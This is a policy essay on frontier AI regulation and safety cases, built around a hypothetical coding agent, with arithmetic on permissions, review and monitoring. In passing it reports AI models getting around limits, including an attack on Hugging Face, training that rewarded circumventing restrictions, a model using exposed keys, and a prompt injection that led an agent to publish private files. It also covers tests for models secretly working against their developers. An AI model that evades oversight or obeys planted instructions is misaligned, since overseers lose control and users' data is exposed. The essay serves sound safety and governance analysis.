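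| EU: Code of Practice | Consider propensities (Appendix 1.3) | Consider interactions with other AI (Appendix 1.3) | Match realistic misuse and expected use (Appendix 3.2) | Consider number of users (Appendix 1.3) |

### How firm the commitments are

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves much of the content up to them. A developer must also explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and regularly send the state a summary of these assessments. These requirements could cover a model that nobody plans to sell, but only for harms that meet the law's definition of catastrophe.

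New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar pattern of published safety plans and incident reports.

OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* fulfils its duty under Californian law. Its Preparedness Framework, which goes beyond the law in places, remains a separate policy. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. A company can therefore make its more ambitious promises in a document that regulators may not be able to enforce under the same law.

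A voluntary framework can become outdated before its replacement is ready, as OpenAI's did with Astra. The April 2025 text says that OpenAI should halt development of a model at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But OpenAI placed Astra at Critical only two weeks after Constantin reported that the rewrite was under way, and it does not appear to have published a finished new framework since. Outsiders therefore have the company's account of its new practices but no complete, current standard to compare them with.

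Anthropic has openly weakened the central commitment in its safety policy. In earlier versions, it promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever competitors did. In the current version, it explains that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace. If Anthropic clearly leads its competitors and has, or will soon have, a model past its threshold for automated AI research, it must now make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development if necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. A second commitment requires it to match competitors that have strong safety measures. Both commitments apply only to models past that threshold.

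Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the same threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times.

Outside evaluators are beginning to examine models' tendencies directly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI links the work to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, so the evaluators' access still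 depends on the company's cooperation.

California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The case suggests that a company can be sued over what its models did even if no one has proved that they crossed a capability threshold.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to make some of the voluntary measures mandatory, and says that Anthropic hopes to formalise its own steps over time. He proposes that the law require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally, as well as before release. Authorities could stop training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to assess the internal model before it began the July test.

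## What a developer would have to argue for each hazard

A developer under an argument duty would have to explain in writing why a stated risk is acceptably low, give its evidence, and defend the argument against skeptics. Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's documentation for training runs are early forms of this. For each hazard, the developer would state a top claim, the smaller claims it depends on, and the evidence for each. It would also say in advance which findings would defeat the top claim, so that those findings would be harder to explain away later.

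Suppose a company sells a coding agent whose model is below every capability threshold, and customers let the agent write to their code repositories. The agent makes ten million runs a day, each a single task for one customer. A framework based only on thresholds would require little explanation from the company, even though the agent could damage a great deal of software.

### Finding hazards that nobody has listed

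An argument can cover only the hazards that somebody has thought of. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two prominent ways of identifying the risks of general-purpose AI. Threat modelling works out how a particular harm could come about, and taxonomies list categories of risk. Both tend to start from harms that people already have in mind. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that companies' frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method.

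Other industries have such methods, including the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which dates from the 1970s and is common in chemical plants. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that a team divides a system into nodes, each with its own function, and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "as well as" and "other than", to what each node should do. The team uses each word to identify a way the system could depart from its design, then asks what might cause that and what would follow.

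For the coding agent, one node is the step where it saves a change to a repository. For "no", the team might consider an agent that reports a change it never made; for "more", one that edits files outside the task; for "as well as", one that makes the right change but also sends the code elsewhere; and for "early", one that releases a change before the tests have finished. None of these failures requires an ability that a capability threshold would cover.

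*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that HAZOP's results are questionable when the boundary of the study is too wide, that the number of deviations can become very large, and that much depends on the analysts. HAZOP also assumes that problems come from departures from the design, so it can miss harm that occurs when everything works as intended, such as the shortage that cautious medicine-ordering agents could create together. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds that HAZOP does not suit situations where somebody is working against the system.

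Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and car making, starts with a list of the losses people want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. Analysts then draw the control structure, which shows the controllers, whom or what they instruct, and the feedback they receive. The controllers may be people, teams, programs or AI agents. For every instruction, the analysts ask whether harm could result if the controller fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force too long or too briefly. They then ask why each of these might happen.

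In the coding agent's case, one instruction is the customer's grant of write access, which the customer might leave in place for months after the job is done. Another is a reviewer's approval of a change, which the reviewer might give before the tests finish, or without reading the request because there are two hundred a day. These mistakes can happen even when the agent has not malfunctioned.

Mylius applied STPA to an imagined agent that does research inside an AI company, and found organisational causes of harm as well as technical ones. In one scenario, staff notice something is wrong but delay shutting the agent down because they want to finish important work, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff similarly advised that the run behind the message-board alert did not need to stop, although nobody has reported that they were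 under commercial pressure.

There is little evidence that STPA finds more than other systematic methods, and Mylius does not claim it does. He compared his results with a published sketch of a safety case that was never meant to be exhaustive. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, but the pilot took little enough staff time that any frontier developer could try the same thing.

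Mylius expects language models to do some of the analysis, because STPA breaks it into small, defined steps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and finds that they introduce hazards. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. A human team would have to check the tool's work, especially if the tool runs on the model under review.

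No method can prove that its list of hazards is complete. But a structured method leaves a record of where the analysts looked, so a critic can point to any controller or guide word they skipped.

### Turning hazards into an argument

According to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator sets goals, and the operator, who knows the system best, has to show how it meets them. This approach suits industries that change too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

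Habli and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI usually consider a model's capabilities apart from any particular use. They point out that the definitions of these capabilities already include a setting. For example, a threshold for helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat implies a user with bad intentions and enough resources to use the help. Their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument therefore joins claims about the model to claims about the system around it and the ethical trade-offs of using it. For the coding agent, the system includes customers' backups, their reviewers and the permissions they grant.

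Clymer and colleagues have the developer first describe everything it plans to deploy and the setting, then name the unacceptable outcomes, then justify its assumptions about the setting, and only then assess how the AI systems might behave. Justifying assumptions matters a great deal for the coding agent, because the developer may be assuming that every customer keeps backups. The developer could instead require backups by having its software refuse write access to any repository without a recent one.

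In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise Clymer and colleagues for concentrating on the decision to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. They want a safety case that begins with development and continues until the developer retires the system. For the coding agent, such a case would record which behaviours training rewarded. That record could have been useful before the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for getting around limits.

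Feakins and colleagues also recommend a hazard log, a running list of hazards and the actions staff must take on each. Some risk will remain after those actions, and a named person has to decide whether to accept it. Under the British principle "as low as reasonably practicable", that person should keep reducing the risk until the effort and expense of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A low rate of bad behaviour in tests would not be enough under this principle if the developer could easily remove the agent's access to live databases.

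### Behaviour under the access granted

To cover harmful tendencies, the developer needs a claim about what the agent will do with the access it actually has. Suppose it claims that the agent will take no more than one seriously damaging action a year across all customers. This depends on three smaller claims:

1. The agent has only the stated permissions and cannot get others.
2. With those permissions, it rarely attempts a bad action, meaning an unauthorised one that could seriously damage a customer.
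3. Review and monitoring stop nearly all the attempts that permissions leave possible.

The developer can begin to support the second claim with tests. If it runs 100,000 tests that represent real use and sees no bad action, the 95% upper bound on the rate (3/n) is about 3 in 100,000. At ten million runs a day, that bound allows up to 300 bad actions a day, or about 110,000 a year. The true number may be much lower, or even zero. To show by testing alone, at the same confidence level, that it is below one a year, the developer would need about 11 billion tests with no bad action, as many runs as its customers make in three years.

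The safeguards around the agent therefore have to reduce the possible harm by a factor of about 110,000. The table uses invented percentages to show what three fairly good safeguards would achieve. Each percentage is the share of the remaining bad actions that the safeguard stops.

| Safeguard | Share stopped | Bad actions left per day | Bad actions left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 300 | about 110,000 |
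| Limits on access | 99% | 3 | about 1,100 |
| Review before a change takes effect | 95% | 0.15 | 55 |
| Monitoring that halts a run | 90% | 0.015 | 5.5 |

Together, these safeguards let through one bad action in 20,000, which is still too many. To get that down to one a year, the limits on access would have to stop about 99.8% rather than 99%. The calculation also depends on how the monitor performs on the cases that reviewers miss, which are likely to be the hard ones. If the monitor stopped only half of those, about 27 bad actions a year would get through. Clymer and colleagues call such failures correlated, and suggest training monitoring models on different data so that they make different mistakes.

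Limits on access are the most promising way to get a large reduction in risk, because they can work whatever the agent tends to do. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitors based on AI models make failures less likely but can't guarantee that they won't happen. It proposes software outside the agent that intercepts each action and applies rules that block an action, require one, allow one without asking, or ask the user to confirm. For the coding agent, the software could block the deletion of live data, require tests before a release, allow edits to a separate copy of the code, and ask before those edits reach the live version.

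Asking about everything would not work. Doshi and colleagues note that people who receive too many requests get used to them and stop paying attention. It would also be very expensive, because at two minutes per run, checking all ten million would take about 42,000 people working eight hours a day. If limits on access left only 1% of runs able to do serious damage, about 420 people could check those.

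A capability test helps support the first claim, that the agent cannot get other permissions. A model that cannot find new software flaws will probably struggle to get round a well-built permission system. But this limitation offers little protection if customers leave passwords in their code, since the agent could use them, just as one of OpenAI's models used exposed keys.

The tests may not represent real use. Suppose 1% of real runs include a live password, none of the tests did, and the agent misuses such a password one time in a hundred. The agent would then take 1,000 bad actions a day, more than three times the supposed upper bound. The developer can partly answer this objection by testing the dangerous situations on purpose. If all 100,000 tests included a live password and the agent misused none, the upper bound for real runs with a live password would be about 3 bad actions a day.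 The developer would then need a separate argument, based on permissions, that the other 99% of runs cannot do serious damage.

Nobody can prove that a model lacks a tendency, particularly when it may recognise a test, but the developer's claim is about a rate under stated conditions, and real use can supply evidence about that rate. If a monitor catches 90% of bad actions and detects none in a day of ten million real runs, that day counts as nine million clean tests, and the upper bound falls from 300 bad actions a day to about 3. The developer has to verify the 90% figure, which it can do by planting bad actions and counting how many the monitor catches. It should also begin with a small share of customers, since the first day's use could otherwise include up to 300 bad actions.

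The developer would have to withdraw or revise the argument if the agent obtained a permission outside the stated list, if the monitor missed more planted actions than claimed, or if real bad actions exceeded the bound. A clean record is also weak evidence about an agent that behaves well until it sees a promising opportunity. Clymer and colleagues suggest arguing that a weaker model lacks the situational awareness and planning ability to behave this way, which is again an inability argument.

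### Whole harmful projects

For combinations, the developer has to claim that, given the other tools and models people can use, no harmful project becomes much more likely because the agent can do part of it. The analysis can begin with the agent's own tools. Doshi and colleagues describe a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading a file and publishing a change are both ordinary actions for a coding agent, so testing each tool alone would not have revealed the problem.

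Doshi and colleagues suggest labelling data as private or public and blocking private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world. They built a formal model of a calendar agent with three tools and used software to check every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the software quickly found leaks, such as private appointment details in an email to colleagues. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is much stronger evidence than a sample of test runs, but it covers only a simplified model of a simple agent, and it holds only if the labels are correct. They chose narrow agents because it is hard to say precisely what a general-purpose agent must never do.

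Other projects involve a person who wants to cause harm, such as someone who uses the coding agent to help slip a hidden flaw into software that many companies rely on. For each such project, the developer has to show either that attempts at the whole project fail in realistic tests, or that the project includes a stage that the agent does not help with and that attackers have no other way to pass.

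The developer could simulate the project with and without the agent. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time without it and 3% with it. The developer would need about 3,800 simulated attempts with the agent, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is feasible in software, where AI systems can play the attackers and reviewers, although they may be poor substitutes for people. A laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices could not feasibly run that many.

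If agents can share work, the tests have to cover groups of them too. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how the quality of dangerous work changes as the number of agents rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Agents could hide their collective abilities, but the developer might detect an extreme case of this by examining a random sample of their work.

A developer can't test its agent with every other company's models, or even know about all of them, but it can make the narrower claim that the agent adds no more than a stated amount to what attackers could do with a listed set of tools on a given date. Other developers, or a body such as AISI that tests several companies' models, could then point out missing tools. The claim would lapse when a new tool let attackers complete a stage they couldn't before, or when someone showed that success at one stage made success at the others more likely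 than the developer had assumed.

### The model with its scaffold, until a retest date

The other arguments assume limits on the agent's abilities, for instance that it cannot break out of its permission system. To cover amplification, the developer has to claim that these limits will hold until a stated date, even with the best scaffold, tools and inference compute that users are likely to apply by then.

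The size of the margin determines the retest date. Suppose the permission system should hold against an agent that can complete hacking tasks of up to eight hours in skilled-human time, and that the developer's best test puts the agent at two hours. If better scaffolds and cheaper computation double the agent's figure every d months, the margin lasts for

t = d × log₂(limit / measured ability)

With a doubling time of six months, the margin would last a year (6 × log₂ 4 months). With a doubling time of three months, it would last six months. If the test had also missed half of the agent's ability, the margin would last only three months, so a cautious developer would retest within that time.

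The doubling time is the weakest part of this calculation. Published trends mostly compare each new model with older ones, whereas the developer needs to know how fast one unchanged model improves as people build better software around it. If the developer records a forecast at each test and compares it with the next result, outsiders can see whether its margins have tended to be too small.

Changes such as a longer memory, a connection to a new kind of tool, or permission for agents to exchange messages should bring the retest forward. Customers may make such changes without telling the developer, which sees the calls to its model but not everything their software does with the answers. The developer could require customers with the widest access to report major changes, and test the most popular outside scaffolds itself.

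The amplification claim would fail if someone stole the weights, if users began spending far more on computation than the developer had tested, or if an outside team found a scaffold that used up the margin. A missed retest should also void the claim, because after that date the developer has no evidence that the margin remains.

### All deployments together

For accumulated harm, the developer needs to make a claim about the total harm across all runs. It could claim that all runs together cause no more than a stated amount of harm a year beyond what would have happened without the agent, and that no single fault can cause more than a stated share of that amount before somebody steps in.

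For the coding agent, much of this harm might come from small security flaws in the code it writes. If one run in 10,000 leaves a flaw that a human programmer would have avoided, the agent adds 1,000 flaws a day. Most might never cause harm, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an attacker who learned to exploit one flaw might find it at thousands of companies. The agent may also repair more flaws than it creates, so the developer has to measure the net effect.

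This would take a lot of data. Suppose human programmers leave a flaw in one change in 1,000, and the agent leaves one more flaw than they do in every 10,000 changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer would have to check about 1.6 million changes from each. The agent makes that many in a few hours, but only automated tools could check so many, and they would miss some flaws. The developer should choose its measures before release and check the same code again after a few months, when more of the flaws will have been found.

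A developer can limit growth in use to what its evidence supports. With the safeguards in the table, ten million runs a day could produce up to 5.5 seriously damaging actions a year. A developer that had promised no more than one a year would have to cap use at about 1.8 million runs a day until it had better evidence or better safeguards.

Releasing updates in stages limits the harm from shared faults. Clymer and colleagues note that unrelated failures become more frequent as a deployment grows, so developers have a chance to notice them, but correlated failures can happen without warning. A staged release will expose a fault that appears on the first day before every customer has the update, but not one that appears only at the end of the financial year, after the rollout is complete. Independent backups and a tested way to restore the previous version help in both cases.

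Agents at different companies can also affect one another. For example, a malicious instruction in a popular software library could reach many agents that read its code. Clymer and colleagues recommend restricting communication between systems and being ready to quarantine those that misbehave. They also warn that shutting down AI systems can be very damaging once hospitals or power grids depend on them. The developer of the coding agent could claim that its customers can maintain their software for a week without the agent, and test this with customers who agree to try. Failure would be an early sign that people are slowly losing their skills, which no test of the model could detect.

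The developer still sees only its own share of the total. If five companies' agents each add 1,000 flaws a day to the same software, each company may truthfully report that its contribution is tolerable. Somebody who receives all five reports has to add them up. The developer's measurements make that possible, but they cannot show that the total is acceptable.

### Which claims developers can support today

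Developers can support some parts of these arguments much better than others.

| Hazard | What a developer can argue now | What it cannot yet argue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tendencies | Permissions block certain actions, and others are rarer than a measured bound in tested situations | The agent has no harmful tendency, or will behave equally well in untested situations |
| Combinations | Certain sequences of actions are impossible for a narrow agent, and whole attacks fail in simulation | No combination with other companies' models and tools is dangerous |
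| Amplification | A model on the developer's own servers has a margin for a few months | The margin will last for years, or after the weights become public |
| Accumulated harm | Countable harms stay below a total, and staged updates limit many shared faults | The agent adds nothing to slow institutional change or to failures among many companies' agents |

The claims in the middle column are mostly about things the developer controls or can count. Clymer and colleagues think that arguments based on control measures can be strong, because a developer can leave a wide margin, but that arguments based on an advanced model's good behaviour will probably need fundamental research. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for making either kind of argument. Control is easiest to argue for a model below the thresholds, since it is less able to evade the measures around it.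 A developer can therefore make a fairly good safety argument for a weak agent with narrow access without first working out how to verify its intentions.

There is also no agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* says no established risk-management standard exists for general-purpose AI. The target of one damaging action a year was made up, and a company could choose a looser one that its evidence happened to meet.

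It is also uncertain whether writing safety cases makes systems safer. Habli and colleagues favour them but acknowledge critics' point that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. A review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise, which Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's argument. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Whatever the format, someone other than the developer has to look for flaws in the argument, because the developer has a product to sell.

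When a developer cannot support a claim, it can change the deployment until a weaker claim is enough. The company with the coding agent could give the agent only read access, let it edit separate copies that customers merge themselves, or limit the number of runs. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, and the company can remove it once the evidence justifies doing so.

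## Whether the duty should depend on a trigger

Writing a safety argument takes staff and time, and someone outside the company has to read it. Requiring one only for models above a capability threshold would exempt the company with the coding agent, but requiring one for every deployment would include a bakery that answers customers with a chatbot. Companies and researchers have proposed several rules between these extremes.

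### Better capability triggers

OpenAI has long wanted to exempt weaker models from the strictest rules. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that developers should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, because applying similar standards to ordinary systems would dilute attention to the dangerous ones. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules, based on capability, that would bind a handful of well-resourced laboratories and spare startups and researchers far from the frontier.

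Lehane would also require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work. That duty would cover harmful tendencies without depending on a capability score, though apparently only at the few laboratories he has in mind.

Existing thresholds depend on a list of dangerous abilities, and a model may acquire one that nobody listed. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes adding a general measure. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If a test text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th correct token a probability of pᵢ, its log-perplexity is

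L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions. The third column of the table assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
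|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model that OpenAI tried on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. So he wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose successive thresholds, measured by perplexity and other tests. The first would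 depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

A measure of general ability could catch a model that is fairly good at everything, which separate domain tests can miss. Developers can also calculate it before they know how to bring out a model's skills. But Pachocki himself lists serious problems with using perplexity as this measure. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and scores are hard to compare across laboratories that use different test texts and training data.

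Mint's *Explained* notes that a comparison also requires the models to divide text into tokens the same way. Suppose one company's tokens average four characters and its model scores 0.80, while another's average five and its model scores 0.95. The second model looks worse but predicts slightly better, at 0.19 per character against 0.20. Scoring by character would solve that problem, but companies would still need a common text to test on. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which other companies can't use. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also says the scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove accuracy.

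Pachocki also concedes that longer reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on its reasoning effort and harness, and the underlying model's perplexity would reflect none of that difference. A limit on perplexity alone might lead companies to improve their models in ways that don't lower it. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, either. Near that minimum, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large gains between them.

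OpenAI's answer is to use other tests alongside perplexity, and Pachocki expects that laboratories willing to share data can find ways to compare their models. The proposal is at an early stage, and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Even a precise limit would give a regulator little information about a weak model with bad tendencies and a billion users.

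### Limits on the risk itself

A risk threshold directly sets how much harm is too much. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. In principle this covers all four hazards, because a large number of users, generous access and a better scaffold all raise the risk. Developers can also choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk, which avoids locking in safeguards that turn out to be poor.

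The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well. Suppose analysts believe that between 2 and 20 attackers will get a model's full help, and that each will have a 1% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then between 0.02 and 2. If the limit were 0.1, the same evidence could support either releasing the model or withholding it, and a company that wanted to release it would have a reason to prefer the low figures. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this incentive. They want risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them, and to count for more as they become more reliable. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits, since doing so requires weighing harms against benefits and deciding how to treat uncertainty.

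Collman and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want companies to act sooner. They argue that safety frameworks already imply a low estimate of the risk they do not cover, and that companies should state that estimate. They want companies to estimate the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability, the chance that a company fails to foresee such an ability or cannot contain it, and the risk that remains after all safeguards.

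The best example Collman and colleagues give is Anthropic's policy of March 2025. It called for a compelling case that no unexamined threat carried substantial risk, but it left persuasion out of its commitments because the company did not understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that not understanding persuasion doesn't justify leaving it out, though a low estimate of its danger would. The same criticism applies to any exemption for models below a threshold.

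Collman and colleagues accept that such numbers would be guesses, but want them anyway because other people can criticise a guess and the company can revise it. They cite NASA as an organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. I find this persuasive for the range above, since a company that publishes an estimate of 0.02 to 2 catastrophes can no longer call the risk negligible. But the argument is a better reason to publish estimates than to make a single number the test for release.

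### Duties on the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes attaching duties to large developers rather than to particular models. A regulator might, for example, cover every company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research. One reason they give is that danger can come from how a company trains, secures and uses its models, as well as from what a finished model can do.

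The July attack and its aftermath fit this view well, because they involved three different models. A duty on OpenAI as a company would have covered all of them, whatever their capability levels. A company also knows its spending before it trains a model, when it can't yet know the model's abilities.

In June, Anthropic proposed rules that combine several triggers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Such a company would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator.

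However, money and computation are poor guides to danger. Like California's law, these rules would miss a small company's biological design tool, or a business that builds agents on other people's models and gives them too much access. As costs fall, the rules would also start to miss dangerous models. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that now takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations would take only 10²⁵ in three years. Anthropic expects something like this and suggests reviewing the criteria every year and eventually moving to capability-based ones. Capability-based criteria would bring back the problem of measuring capability, but only for deciding which companies to cover. A covered company would still have to report on its weaker models.

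### A duty on every deployment

British law offers a model of a duty with no trigger. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its work does not expose employees or the public to risks to their health and safety. People who design, make or supply equipment for use at work have a similar duty. Inspectors can prosecute before anyone has been hurt, and the employer then has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

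An AI version of the duty could apply the same standard to other serious harm. A hospital that used an ordering agent would have to limit what the agent could buy, and the agent's developer would have to test updates before sending them to every hospital. Neither could defend itself just by showing that the model was below a threshold. Unlike rules for large developers, the duty would also cover a business that gives an agent more access than it needs.

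What such a duty requires depends on the risk, so it need not ruin small firms. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The bakery's chatbot would need almost no attention if it could only give opening hours and prices. British employers with fewer than five employees don't have to write down their risk assessments.

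A more serious objection is that "reasonably practicable" is vague where nobody has established good practice. A factory owner can look up the usual guard for a machine, but nobody has settled how to supervise a thousand AI agents. Companies might learn what the duty meant only when a court decided they had broken it. Supporters can reply that regulators can publish codes of practice and update them faster than Parliament can change a law. However, the first codes for AI would depend on weak evidence.

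Britain does not rely on the general duty alone. Under separate rules, a chemical site that holds 25 tonnes of chlorine or more has to send the regulator a full safety report. A site with several dangerous substances, each below its own threshold, has to add up the fractions for substances that pose the same broad kind of hazard. If it holds a quantity qᵢ of each substance and the threshold for that substance is Qᵢ, it owes a report when

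q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

Nobody appears to have proposed this for AI, but it would address a weakness of separate capability thresholds. In the factory attack example, the threshold at each stage was a 0.5 chance of success. Dividing a model's chance at each stage by 0.5 and adding the results gives its score. The weak model, with a 0.1 chance at every stage, would score 0.6 and not trigger a report. The middling model, with a 0.4 chance at every stage, would score 2.4 and trigger one, even though it crosses no single threshold. Skills don't add up like tonnes of chemicals, and the result would depend on which skills the regulator grouped together. Still, a crude sum would identify models that need a test of the whole project.

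The British arrangement also separates duties that proposals for AI often treat as one. Every employer must control its risks, those with five or more employees must record their assessments, and only a few must submit a full safety report to the regulator.

### The case for narrow frameworks

Some people who take these hazards seriously still doubt that wider duties would reduce them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He preferred that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. He thought critics should ask how often a company improves its framework and whether it resolves its open questions.

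Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says that policies should aim for something like the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He fears that burdensome requirements with modest benefits will take safety staff away from more important work, lead people to satisfy the wording rather than the purpose, and turn them against safety in general.

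Karnofsky bases this partly on how the old policy worked. He credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons, because this took cooperation from people in many departments and the policy required them to cooperate. Even so, he is unsure that this was worth the effort. The effect on security was mixed. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, and he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against other threats. The next level appeared to require protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without something close to a pause.

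Test results have also been inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic says laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time the trials finish. Karnofsky had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but an uncertain result is a poor basis for asking rivals to stop.

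Karnofsky argues that a rigid promise can tie a company to measures that no longer help, though he grants that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning. People who distrust AI companies will see this as an argument for flexibility from somebody who works at one. But his argument is mainly about promises to take particular measures or to stop. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to explain the risk, and the same rewrite of Anthropic's policy introduced Risk Reports that cover even the company's weak public models.

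A stronger reason to keep that duty narrow is the number of reviewers a broad one would need. Suppose a proper review takes three experts one month. Five large companies that each publish two reports a year would need two or three full-time reviewers. If 10,000 businesses each wrote one argument a year, they would need 2,500. Without those reviewers, most arguments would go unread, and companies would soon learn that they only had to submit a neat document.

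### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November combines several of these approaches. It appeared shortly before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported. Amodei wants a law to contain at least five elements:

1. Companies assess the risk whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and publicly report serious incidents.
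2. Government bodies or licensed third parties test frontier models, and the government can block those that pose unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like that of its employees.
4. Companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The government can limit the pace of development.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes Amodei's proposals. For the fifth, he suggests either capping the computation that companies use for AI research or barring models that reach certain capabilities without a matching improvement in safety. According to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), he prefers the second option because it gives companies a direct reason to make models safer.

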